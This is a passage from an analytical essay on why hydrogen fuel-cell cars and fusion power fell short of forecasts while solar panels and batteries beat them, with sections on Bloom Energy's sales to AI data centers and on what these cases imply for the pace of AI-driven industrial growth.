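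South Korea has come closest to success. Hyundai had sold 50,262 hydrogen vehicles there by October 2026, according to *Hyundai Leads the Charge in Hydrogen Vehicle Sales in South Korea* (Linders, 2026). That total is only a tenth of the number Hyundai planned to be able to build each year by 2030.

China wants 100,000 fuel-cell vehicles by 2030, and BMW plans to start series production in 2028, but truck operators have become more doubtful. In a survey by the German research institute Oeko-Institut, reported by Argus Media, the share of respondents who expected hydrogen trucks to be standard or partly in use by 2030 fell from 80% in 2021 to 44% in 2025.

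### Cost "at high volume"

During these years, the DOE published estimates showing that car fuel cells were getting much cheaper. Its contractor, Strategic Analysis, uses techno-economic analysis to estimate what an 80-kilowatt system would cost if it were built from the best components demonstrated in laboratories and produced at a chosen rate, most prominently 500,000 systems a year. According to Strategic Analysis (2026), the purpose is to find which parts contribute most to the cost, so that the DOE can direct research money toward them.

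A large assumed volume makes sense for that purpose. If a factory made only a few hundred systems, the cost of underused machines would hide the benefit of a better catalyst. But readers can easily mistake the same number for what fuel cells actually cost. The U.S. Department of Energy's fact sheet *Progress and Accomplishments in Hydrogen and Fuel Cells* (2016) opens its cost section with a 50% reduction in "high volume automotive fuel cell costs" since 2007. It then calls its $53 per kilowatt a "modeled cost" at 500,000 units a year, but no carmaker had ever reached either that price or that volume.

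Cost estimates fell toward the DOE's targets, but the DOE repeatedly postponed them. A presentation by Papageorgopoulos (2012) showed the high-volume cost falling from $108 per kilowatt in 2006 to $49 in 2011, with a target of $30 for 2017. Wilson and colleagues later restated the older figures with a higher platinum price and other corrections, which raised the 2011 figure to $57, and they estimated $45 for 2017. By then the target was $40 for 2020, and $30 had become an "ultimate" target with no date. In 2020, Padgett and Kleen gave 2025 as the target date for $40.

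Wilson and colleagues also published the cost at smaller volumes, which makes it possible to see how much the assumption mattered.

| System | Systems per year | Cost per kilowatt | Cost of an 80 kW system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeled on a car on sale in 2017 | 1,000 | $230 | $18,400 |
| Laboratory design | 1,000 | $179 | $14,320 |
| Laboratory design | 10,000 | $79 | $6,320 |
| Laboratory design | 20,000 | $64 | $5,120 |
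| Laboratory design | 100,000 | $50 | $4,000 |
| Laboratory design | 500,000 | $45 | $3,600 |
| DOE target for 2020 | 500,000 | $40 | $3,200 |

The 2017 estimate was within $5 of the target. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the design they expected for 2020 would meet the target exactly if its air compressor met its own cost goal. But world sales from 2020 to 2025 totaled about 93,000 vehicles, less than a fifth of the annual volume used in the estimate.

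The first row is $185 above the $45 estimate. The larger volume accounts for $134 of that difference and the better design for $51. The design improvements were unproven in a car. The system on sale, modeled on Toyota's Mirai, had titanium plates, while the laboratory design had cheaper stainless steel ones. It also used about 0.3 grams of platinum per kilowatt, compared with roughly 0.11 in the laboratory design. Strategic Analysis assumed that Toyota needed the extra platinum to make the system last ten years. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that engineers still had to combine the laboratory components into a complete system that could survive on the road.

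The U.S. Department of Energy's (DOE) other cost estimates for systems on or near the market are hard to reconcile. In 2014 the DOE put technology planned for sale around 2016 at about $280 per kilowatt, even at 20,000 units a year. IPHE, an intergovernmental hydrogen partnership, later reported a DOE estimate of $165 per kilowatt for commercially available systems at 3,000 units a year. Any split of the cost difference between production volume and design is therefore rough, but each of these figures is more than three times the high-volume estimate from the same period.

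The curve also shows that a carmaker would get three-quarters of the saving from volume by making 10,000 systems a year, far fewer than 500,000. Based on interpolation between the published points, the laboratory design would have cost about $90 per kilowatt at Hyundai's 2025 sales volume and about $170 at Toyota's. Going from 20,000 systems a year to 500,000 would save only about $1,500 per car, which is hardly enough to explain why so few people bought fuel cell cars.

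Wilson and colleagues gave a 90% confidence range of $49 to $56 for the cost at 100,000 systems a year. The range allows for uncertainty about inputs such as the price of the compressor and the membrane material. Like the cultured meat estimates, though, it is conditional, in this case on an order for 100,000 systems. Including uncertainty about demand would have made the range several times wider.

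The DOE has since used a smaller volume for trucks, with a target of $80 per kilowatt by 2030 if each factory makes 20,000 stacks a year, Utility Dive reports. Even that volume looks ambitious, because worldwide sales of fuel-cell trucks fell 55% to about 530 in the first half of 2026 (Bergenson, 2026, *Global Fuel-Cell Truck Sales Plunge 55% as Battery-Electric Trucks Surge*).

### Why so few people bought the cars

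Manufacturing cost was an obstacle. By the DOE's figures, a system like the 2017 Mirai's cost nearly $15,000 more than the high-volume version, not counting the hydrogen tank, battery and electric motor. A carmaker had to absorb the difference, find a subsidy or charge the customer. But the cost was high largely because sales were low, so it can't fully explain the low sales.

Refueling was probably a bigger problem. Owners of battery cars can often charge at home, but hydrogen drivers depend entirely on stations. Investors had little reason to build stations for a few thousand cars, and the lack of stations discouraged people from buying the cars. SNE Research says that inadequate refueling infrastructure and limited sales regions constrain demand for hydrogen passenger cars. Argus Media notes that hydrogen driving in the United States is still largely confined to California.

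Hydrogen was also expensive. California's largest station chain raised its price to $36 per kilogram in 2023. A Mirai goes about 70 miles on a kilogram, so fuel cost roughly 50 cents a mile, about three times as much as in a 30-mile-per-gallon car with gasoline at $5. The price was high partly because stations had too few customers, so more cars would have reduced it. The energy losses are harder to avoid. The DOE's efficiency target for equipment that makes hydrogen from electricity and water was 65%, and the Mirai's fuel cell reaches 64% at best. At those efficiencies, at most 42% of the original electricity reaches the motor, before counting the energy needed to compress the gas, while a battery car delivers most of it.

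Battery prices, meanwhile, fell much faster than most forecasters expected. Worldwide sales of electric vehicles reached 20.7 million in 2025, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Global EV sales reach 20.7 million units in 2025, growing by 20%* (2026), or about 1,300 for every fuel-cell vehicle sold. Bergenson reports that 158,000 battery trucks were sold in the same six months as those 530 fuel-cell trucks, even though trucks were expected to suit hydrogen better than cars because they are heavy and travel far.

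Sales by country help separate these causes. Hyundai makes the same Nexo for different markets, so its production cost hardly varies between them. Yet in the first half of 2026, buyers bought 3,304 fuel-cell vehicles in South Korea and 14 in Europe. This gap must have causes other than production cost, which could include stations, subsidies and loyalty to a domestic brand. Such factors probably account for most of the cars' failure, though a much cheaper car would have attracted more buyers and, through them, more stations.

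Hydrogen cars differ from cultured meat, where engineers still struggle with the process itself. A better fuel cell designed by AI would have helped Toyota, but drivers would still have had nowhere to refuel. Selling the cars in volume also required someone to build a fuel network and run it at a loss for years while batteries improved.

### Data centers start buying

Developers of AI data centers now wait years for large gas turbines, and often for a grid connection as well. Many have turned to Bloom Energy, a California company that makes solid-oxide fuel cells. Its customers install the fuel cells next to the data center and run them on natural gas, so they don't need a hydrogen network.

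Bloom Energy (2026) reported revenue of $1,065 million for the second quarter of 2026, up 166% from a year earlier. It was the company's first quarter with revenue above $1 billion. Sales of fuel cells and related products made up $935 million. The company earned $196 million for shareholders, after losing $43 million in the same quarter of 2025.

Bloom Energy underestimated its 2026 revenue and raised its forecast twice. In February, it expected $3.1 billion to $3.3 billion. In July, it raised that to between $3.9 billion and $4.2 billion. After third-quarter revenue of $1.24 billion, it raised the forecast again, to between $4.4 billion and $4.6 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bloom Energy (BE) Q3 2026* (2026).

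Bloom Energy is expanding its factories to keep up with demand. Utility Dive reported that it was on track to double annual capacity to 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. According to MarketBeat, chief executive KR Sridhar told investors that the current site could eventually reach 5 gigawatts a year and that Bloom was adding "hundreds of megawatts a quarter". Sridhar expects automation to keep the number of workers on the factory floor the same. Bloom's cumulative deliveries are more than 2.05 gigawatts according to a company presentation, but about 1.4 gigawatts according to Utility Dive.

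These results call for some caution. Bloom recorded $373 million of its first-quarter revenue, about half the total, from related parties, a category that includes joint ventures it partly owns. In the second quarter the figure was under $3 million. 董's *晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元！*, a Chinese account of the October earnings call, reports that Bloom had a net cash outflow of $181 million after investment in the third quarter. Bloom's finance chief attributed this partly to customers paying after delivery, and warned that the cost of starting new production lines would reduce margins in 2027.

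The cells' performance is also disputed. Hunterbrook's *Do Bloom’s Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?* argues that data centers would probably have to burn more gas, install more cells and replace them more often than developers usually assume. Hunterbrook's affiliated investment fund can profit from such reports. Bloom did not answer Hunterbrook's questions for that article, though it had rejected the claims about its accounts in an earlier one. Bloom's provision for warranty claims rose from $20 million to $78 million in the first half of 2026. Some increase is normal when sales grow this fast, so the larger provision doesn't settle the dispute, but years of operating data from the new sites would.

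### Do these sales vindicate the old forecasts?

Enthusiasts around 2000 were right that companies could manufacture fuel cells in large numbers at a profit, as Bloom now does. But their forecasts were about cars, hydrogen and low prices. Bloom sells a different kind of cell, fueled by natural gas, to customers who can pay far more than a driver can.

Its results allow a rough estimate of how much more. At 2 gigawatts a year, a factory delivers 500 megawatts a quarter. If Bloom delivered no more than that in the second quarter, its product revenue came to at least $1,870 per kilowatt:

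$$\frac{\$935\ \text{million}}{500{,}000\ \text{kW}} = \$1{,}870\ \text{per kW}$$

Bloom's price per kilowatt is eight times the DOE's cost estimate for the Mirai's system and more than 40 times its high-volume estimate. The comparison is loose, because one figure is a price and the others are costs, and a generator that runs day and night has to last much longer than a car engine. Still, an 80-kilowatt system at Bloom's price would have cost about $150,000, so no carmaker could have sold a family car with one.

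Data-center developers accept such prices because delay costs them more. On the October call, Sridhar quoted the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia as saying that each quarter of delay costs a one-gigawatt data center $10 billion in lost revenue. That is $10,000 per kilowatt, over five times the estimated price of the fuel cells. Both men have a commercial interest in the claim, and the figure measures revenue rather than profit, but fast delivery would still be worth paying for even if the figure were several times too high. Bloom says it supplied power to an Oracle site in Utah within two months of announcing the project.

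Sridhar says customers are choosing fuel cells because they are better, and there is some evidence for that. The utility American Electric Power plans to use up to 700 megawatts of Bloom's systems that can work with carbon capture. Solid-oxide cells suit carbon capture because they keep the fuel's exhaust separate from the air. Bloom's gross margin on products also rose from 33% to 37% in a year. Larger volumes could be making each unit cheaper, as the DOE's model would predict, or scarcity could be letting Bloom charge more. Bloom's published results don't show which explanation is right.

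On balance, developers seem to be buying fuel cells more to avoid the wait for turbines than because fuel cells have proved better on cost or performance. This will be easier to judge once turbine makers catch up with their orders. If developers keep buying fuel cells when turbines are available just as quickly, cost or performance will be the reason, whereas a collapse in orders would show that they mainly wanted power sooner.

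The speed of the expansion is relevant to AI takeoff either way, because it shows how quickly a manufacturer can expand when wealthy buyers suddenly want its product. Bloom could respond quickly because it already had a working process, an assembly plant that opened in 2013 and a cell factory that opened in 2022. It had been promising cheap, clean power since the early 2000s and had accumulated almost $4 billion in losses by the end of 2025. Even after expanding to 2 gigawatts a year, Bloom would need five years of output to supply a single 10-gigawatt AI cluster.

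## Fusion power and its repeated delays

Scientists and governments have been giving dates for the first fusion power plant since the 1950s, but nobody has built one yet. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, as happens in the Sun. Physicists have done it in laboratories for decades. Getting more energy out than they put in has been harder, and a power plant would have to do that almost continuously for years.

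### What a plant needs besides a burning plasma

Most designs would fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) gives the reaction, with energies in millions of electron volts:

$$\mathrm{D + T \rightarrow He\ (3.56\ MeV) + n\ (14.03\ MeV)}$$

The fuel has to be a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from their atoms. ITER, the international reactor under construction in southern France, will heat its plasma to more than 150 million degrees and use magnets to hold it away from the walls. It is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped design that Soviet scientists first ran in 1958. In a burning plasma, the helium nuclei produced by fusion supply most of the heat that keeps the reaction going.

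A burning plasma need not produce any spare electricity. ITER aims for 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10. If a plant turned heat into electricity at 40% efficiency, and its heating system also wasted 60% of the electricity supplied to it, the balance would be:

$$0.4 \times (500 + 50) - \frac{50}{0.4} = 95\ \text{MW}$$

Refrigerators and pumps could use up most of that 95 megawatts. The efficiencies are illustrative, and ITER will have no turbine. The gap was much wider at the US National Ignition Facility, which in 2022 became the first to get more energy from a fusion reaction than it delivered to the fuel. Its lasers delivered about 2 megajoules and the reaction released about 3, but the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid.

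Tritium is scarce because it decays, with a half-life of about 12 years. A gigawatt of fusion power sustained for a year burns about 56 kilograms, while the world's civilian stock is around 25 to 30 kilograms. A plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs neutrons. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons escape, so the lithium layer also needs a material such as beryllium or lead that releases extra neutrons when struck by one. ITER will test this way of making tritium but won't depend on it for fuel.

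The neutrons also carry about 80% of the energy, and they damage whatever stops them. They knock atoms out of place and create helium inside steel, which can make the steel swell and turn brittle. ITER will provide only limited evidence about this damage at first. Its first phase with deuterium and tritium will use about 1% of the neutron exposure in the project's specification, according to *The ITER Project* (Becoulet, 2024).

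Superconducting magnets have to hold the plasma in place without using too much power. ITER's largest magnet system has more than 6,000 tonnes of cold metal and stores 41 gigajoules, almost 40 times as much as the record holder at the CERN physics laboratory. Stronger magnets would permit smaller machines. If the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure stays the same, fusion power per unit of volume rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field would give 16 times the power from the same volume. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of research at MIT, is counting on stronger magnets to make smaller machines possible.

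Finally, the plant has to run most of the time. ITER's main target is a 400-second pulse. A plant that ran 30% of the year instead of 90% would have three times the capital cost per kilowatt-hour. Repairs would be slow because neutrons make the interior radioactive, so remotely operated machines would have to do the work.

### Seventy years of dates

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would find a way to control fusion within two decades. The US government's 1976 plan was more careful, describing five research programs with different budgets. The most generous, which assumed annual spending several times the existing level, would lead to a demonstration plant in 1990. Three slower programs would produce one in 1993, 1998 and 2005. The fifth, with a flat budget, might never produce one.

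Congress passed a law in 1980 that aimed for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but it didn't provide the money. By the 1990s, after inflation, spending was below even the flat budget. The 1976 dates were conditional estimates, much like the cultured meat cost studies, and their main condition, funding, was never met. The missed dates therefore don't show whether the planners judged the engineering correctly, since nobody tried the faster programs.

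ITER has had more money but has still fallen behind schedule. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed it in 1985, and construction began in 2010. Its founders originally expected to finish building it in 2016.

| Schedule | First plasma | Deuterium-tritium operation | Years still to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2010 | 2018 | 2026 | |
| July 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 | 17 |
| November 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | 19 |
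| July 2024 | 2034, with a more complete machine | 2039 | 15 |

The first two rows come from World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*, and ITER (2016) announced the dates in the third. In the 14 years from 2010 to 2024, the wait for deuterium-tritium operation shortened by only two years.

The 2010 revision was small and came when the members approved a full plan. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the estimated cost of the American share had risen from $1.1 billion to $3.9 billion and that its completion date had slipped by 20 years. The Department of Energy had promised hardware before the design was complete, and its estimates rose as engineers worked out the details. The department also couldn't set a firm schedule of its own because the international schedule was unreliable.

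ITER (2024) blamed the 2024 revision on the pandemic, components that proved harder to make than expected, poor quality control and planning that was "too optimistic". ITER points out that the nine-year change in the first column exaggerates the delay, because the plasma planned for 2025 was a brief test at less than 1% of full current, in a machine without some of its key parts. The full magnetic system slipped by about three years and deuterium-tritium operation by four. This correction to the comparison with 2016 is fair, but deuterium-tritium operation is still 12 years behind the 2010 schedule.

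Private companies have promised much earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems originally set a 2025 target for its SPARC tokamak to produce more fusion energy than is put into the plasma, and later moved the target to 2027. In August 2026, the company's article *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) still described this as a future achievement. The company plans to follow SPARC with a power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Investors continue to fund the company, which reported another $1 billion in July, for a total of $4 billion (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026).

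Helion, based in Washington state, promised even more, saying its Polaris prototype could demonstrate net electricity, or more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. It also agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a plant named Orion, which was to produce at least 50 megawatts after starting up in 2028. In *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, Neuhauser (2026) found that the company had weakened both goals. Polaris now has to demonstrate only "electricity from fusion", which could be less than the machine uses. Orion is to "begin initial operations in 2028", and a Helion executive said that full power won't come before 2029 or 2030. A week later, in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*, Stiffler (2026) reported that investors had added $35 million.

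In a survey cited by the Congressional Research Service, 70% of private fusion companies still expected fusion to supply a grid by the end of 2035, and 89% by the end of the 2030s. They were divided on whether the plants would be commercially viable by then. These forecasts should be discounted as much as those of cultured meat companies, because fusion companies also need investors.

### How much was physics, and how much was money?

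Much of the early delay occurred because plasmas were unstable and leaked heat much faster than simple theory predicted. In 1958 British researchers announced that their ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion in a hot plasma, but they withdrew the claim within months. It took until 1997 for the European tokamak JET to produce 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a record gain for a tokamak but still below one.

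Some of the physics is still unsettled, particularly for unconventional designs. Neuhauser describes two papers from 2026 that question Helion's approach. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Helion's design also requires the fuel's nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner, a German plasma physicist, found that they probably can't. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and that the fusion happens before the nuclei cool. Measuring net electricity from Polaris would have done much to settle the argument, but Helion has dropped that goal.

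Lack of money explains why the United States never tried the faster programs of 1976. It also affected ITER. The United States left the project in 1999, after Congress objected to its technical basis, size and cost. The remaining partners designed a smaller machine, and the United States later rejoined. Fusion Power Associates' *US ITER Cost Estimates Revealed* (2014) describes a 2011 estimate that annual US funding would have to rise from $80 million to $350 million to meet the 2019 date for first plasma. In 2014 the project received $199.5 million.

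More money might not have kept the project on schedule for 2019, though, because other members' parts were also late. Seven members make components for one machine, and a late or defective part from any of them can delay the rest.

### ITER's cracked pipes and distorted steel

ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the plasma, consists of nine wedge-shaped sectors. Before installing a sector, workers attach two large magnet coils and a thermal shield, whose panels keep heat away from the magnets. Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues explain in *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues* how defects in both the shield and the sectors stopped assembly.

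In December 2021, acceptance tests found three leaks in the shield's cooling pipes, which are about 2 millimeters thick. Chlorine compounds left over from a silver-coating process were trapped beside the welds and, together with stress in the metal, had cracked the pipes all the way through. The leaks were all in one kind of panel, which accounted for about a kilometer of pipe, so the problem initially looked local. By September 2022, engineers had found shallower cracks in other pipes, and ITER decided to replace all 23 kilometers of pipe.

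Workers had lowered the first complete module into the assembly pit in May 2022, before anyone knew how far the cracking extended.

Engineers found the other defect at about the same time. Each 440-tonne sector consists of four segments, and welding them together had distorted the edges where one sector meets the next. The automated machines that were to join the sectors need precise edges, so some machines could no longer follow the joint or even fit into the space. ITER's *A clear picture is emerging* estimated that workers would have to add about 73 kilograms of metal to one sector, 100 to another and 400 to the worst.

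ITER first planned to repair the edges in the pit, but there was too little room for the tools. Since the module also had to come out to have its pipes replaced, engineers decided to take it apart and accept a delay of about three years. They scanned the edges to within a tenth of a millimeter, tested the new welds on sample pieces, and developed five kinds of portable milling machine because they couldn't ship the sectors to a factory with a large enough fixed machine.

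The pipe repair was also set back when some panels corroded after sitting in a humid port, partly because their silver coating was thinner than specified. Engineers removed the silver and polished the steel underneath, which reflects heat almost as well. As a precaution, ITER also ordered two new sets of panels while workers repaired two old sets.

The first repaired module entered the pit in April 2025. The seventh went in on November 25–26, 2026, in a 24-hour operation with less than 5 centimeters of clearance on each side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Installation has averaged about one module every three months, and the last two should be in place by mid-2027. Assembly is roughly six months ahead of the 2024 schedule. The next step is welding the nine sectors into one sealed chamber.

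Some of this speed came from the failure. Nuclear Engineering International reported that workers learned enough from taking the first module apart to make assembly 2.5 to 3 times faster. Even nine copies of a component were enough for substantial learning, though some of it came from an unplanned accident.

Three years of repairs explain at most a quarter of ITER's delay. Deuterium-tritium operation slipped by 12 years between the 2010 and 2024 schedules, and eight of those years had accumulated by 2016, before anyone found the defects. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, has said that the 2016 schedule would have failed even without the defects and the pandemic, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline to be submitted in June*. Problems with making and assembling parts probably still explain more than a quarter of the delay, because they also include unfinished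 designs and optimistic assembly plans.

### A weak example of failed scale-up

Fusion never reached mass manufacture. Cultured meat companies have a product, and have built tanks and at least one large plant to make more of it. No fusion company has a working power plant to copy, so there is no record of what happened when someone tried to build a hundred of them. Fusion is therefore a weaker example of failed scale-up than cultured meat. It is better evidence about the first unit of a complicated machine. (Large one-off projects of many kinds run late and over budget, so even that evidence isn't peculiar to fusion.)

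An industrial explosion could run on solar panels, gas turbines and fission reactors, all of which already work. A forecast of AI takeoff that assumes fusion plants by a certain date has to allow time to get a first plant working, and then more time for factories to produce copies.

### What AI has shortened so far

AI's clearest contribution is to plasma control. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported training an AI controller in a simulator and then using it to run the magnetic coils of a real tokamak. The controller held the plasma in several configurations, including two separate plasmas at once. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used AI on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to predict an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the machine to avoid it. Both experiments addressed a problem that fusion researchers had faced since ZETA, but neither involved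 a burning plasma.

AI also speeds up simulation and design. Neural networks can approximate slow calculations of plasma turbulence thousands of times faster, so designers can compare many more options before building anything. Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced in 2025 that they would use AI and a fast simulator named TORAX to plan how to operate SPARC. If this works, SPARC could need fewer experimental runs to reach its target.

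These tools don't replace the years of exposure needed to find out how a wall ages under neutrons, or produce the tritium for a first plant. Nor do they weld a vessel. ITER's repairs allow a rough estimate of how much faster thinking could have helped. Forty months passed between the first leaks and the return of a repaired module to the pit. Engineers spent about nine of those establishing how far the cracks had spread, and another ten passed before workers lifted the installed module out in July 2023. The remaining 21 months went mostly on dismantling, repair and reassembly. If AI had reduced the first 19 months to nothing, the recovery would have gone 1.9 times as fast:

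$$\frac{40}{21} \approx 1.9$$

That is probably generous, because workers were already dismantling another module during those 19 months. Better inspection software might have helped more by catching the distorted edges at the factory. Noh and colleagues recommend machining the edges at the end of manufacturing, after the welding that distorts them.

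## Solar panels and batteries, which grew faster than forecast

Companies produced far more solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, and sold them for far less, than most official and commercial forecasters expected. Cultured meat, fuel-cell cars and fusion, by contrast, all fell short of their supporters' predictions.

### Solar forecasts and installations

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects the growth of each energy source in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. The outlooks of 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017). The cumulative totals in Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) imply that the real figure was about 48 gigawatts. The world had already exceeded the top of the projected range before the last of those outlooks appeared,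 adding 6 gigawatts in 2008 and 8 in 2009.

Unearthed belongs to Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy and had a motive to pick the worst forecasts. But pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a review of outlooks back to 1993 that also found that even the most favorable scenarios vastly underestimated solar power.

The IEA replies that its main scenario is not a forecast and only shows where existing policies would lead. That defense is reasonable for a long-range scenario, but it doesn't cover the agency's five-year renewables forecasts, which missed in much the same way. In 2016 the climate news site Carbon Brief found that these forecasts consistently showed growth dropping in the first year and then holding steady at the lower rate, although actual growth had increased every year for a decade.

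Commercial forecasters also underestimated solar growth. The trade publication PV Tech reviewed the 2019 forecasts of two research companies, BloombergNEF and Wood Mackenzie. In 2020, the industry installed about 135 gigawatts, more than Wood Mackenzie had expected in any year through 2024.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| IEA, 2002–2010: 1–5 GW added in 2015 | About 48 GW |
| BloombergNEF, 2019: 124–157 GW added in 2021 | 141 GW in Gapminder's series, though BloombergNEF later raised its own forecast to 160–209 GW |
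| Wood Mackenzie, 2019: no more than 120–125 GW a year through 2024 | 595 GW in 2024 |

The last outcome, 664 gigawatts added in 2025, comes from *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026-2030* (2026), a report by the industry association SolarPower Europe. The association rates panels by their direct-current output, and its totals are higher than Gapminder's. Growth in annual additions has slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. For 2026 the association expects additions to fall to 612 gigawatts, the first decline in more than 20 years, mainly because China stopped guaranteeing a price for electricity from new projects in June 2025. It has also cut its forecast of total capacity in 2030 from 7.1 to 6.6 terawatts. Forecasters who have learned to correct for the IEA's underestimates could now overestimate growth.

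### Battery prices

The average lithium-ion battery pack cost $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher, BloombergNEF's head of clean transport. At those prices, a 75-kilowatt-hour car battery would have cost about $110,000 in 2010 and about $8,100 in 2025. The price fell by an average of 16% a year.

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that projections by the IEA and by the models behind international climate assessments systematically overestimated the cost of batteries and underestimated how many would be sold. When they instead forecast battery prices by extending the learning curve from a series of past years, most of the later prices fell within the forecasts' 95% ranges.

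BloombergNEF expects battery pack prices to fall by only 3% in 2026, to $105 per kilowatt-hour, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). At the average rate since 2010, they would fall to about $91. The more cautious figure may be right this time, because part of the recent decline doesn't reflect cheaper production. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the 2025 fall to surplus factory capacity, intense competition and a shift to a cheaper chemistry, even as battery metals became more expensive. Prices of packs for stationary storage fell 45% in one year, to $70, according to ESS News' *Lithium-ion battery pack prices fall to $108/kWh*. It is therefore hard to tell from a learning curve fitted to such prices whether production improved or manufacturers accepted lower profits.

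### Why forecasters missed

One cause was the habit of projecting flat yearly additions. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* examines a well-known graph by Auke Hoekstra in which the *World Energy Outlook* projections look almost horizontal. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then assumed that additions would stay there. For a fast-growing industry, this amounts to predicting that yearly additions will immediately stop growing, though it can look cautious because it assumes neither a boom nor a slump. If the world had kept adding solar capacity at its 2010 rate, it would have had 250 gigawatts by 2022 instead of the 1,047 it actually had.

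Modelers also assumed that costs would stop falling. In many climate-policy models, panels get cheaper as people install them, and people install more as they get cheaper. Without limits, the modeled world can switch to solar power faster than anyone could build the panels, so modelers capped how fast capacity could grow and set a floor below which the cost could not go. Way and colleagues show that real costs repeatedly fell through those floors, and they know of no empirical evidence for using floors at all. They also collected 2,905 model projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, while the actual rate was 15%. Over ten years, the average projected rate would have reduced the cost of a $100 system to $77, while the actual rate reduced it to about $20.

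The modelers faced a real problem, because growth must have some limit and, as Way and colleagues acknowledge, it's difficult to know where that limit lies. The modelers' mistake was to guess the limits and then treat the results as informative about solar power, when the guesses had largely determined the results.

Policy was the third cause, because a scenario restricted to existing policies leaves out future subsidies by design. Financing assumptions mattered too, because most of the cost of a solar plant comes before it sells any electricity. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* notes that the IEA's expectations for renewables rose significantly when it updated its assumed financing costs in 2020.

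Forecasters also gave too little weight to Chinese investment in factories. Panel prices fell from $4.15 per watt in 2008 to $0.95 in 2012, while Chinese companies were coming to dominate production. A learning curve starting from the 2008 price, with the 23% fall per doubling that researchers later estimated, gives about $2.00 for 2012. Chinese expansion would seem to explain the difference. But a shortage of purified silicon had inflated the 2008 price. Between 2004 and 2007, panels became 11% more expensive even though total capacity nearly tripled. A curve starting from 2004, before the worst of the shortage, gives $1.08 for 2012, close to what happened. On that reading, the Chinese factories helped to bring prices back to an old trend, after a bottleneck had kept them above it for most of eight years. (The comparison is rough. The price series switches in 2010 to benchmark prices for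 panels sold in Europe, as Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) explains.)

### Testing the methods on old data

Researchers can test a forecasting method by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available in an earlier year and comparing it with what happened. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy technologies. They tested six formulas. The simplest related cost to time (a generalized Moore's law), to cumulative production (the learning curve, or Wright's law) or to annual production. The others added a one-year lag to the learning curve or combined two of these variables.

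The learning curve gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law did almost as well. The two are hard to separate because production of most of the technologies grew exponentially, so cumulative production also grew at an almost constant percentage rate over time. One formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

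Forecast errors were larger for years further in the future. Nagy and colleagues used solar data ending in 2009 to predict that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. They predicted 2 cents for 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Later work made the error ranges testable. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how large the error in a Moore's law forecast should be, given how far ahead it looks. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, did the same for learning curves, using data on 51 technologies. Way and colleagues report that across roughly 6,000 such forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead, the actual errors closely matched the predicted ones. The method therefore has a known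 accuracy, which is rare in technology forecasting.

Experts predicted energy technology costs less accurately than statistical models did. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from surveys in which specialists gave a range of likely costs, and the others came from four statistical models based on either time or deployment. The models' 5th to 95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central estimates were closer for five of the six technologies.

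Both groups were too pessimistic, with central estimates above the real cost in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues think this was probably due to policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector. Because the six technologies are related and the comparison covers at most ten years, the results are closer to one test than six. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an institute involved in the study, warns against concluding that models beat experts in general.

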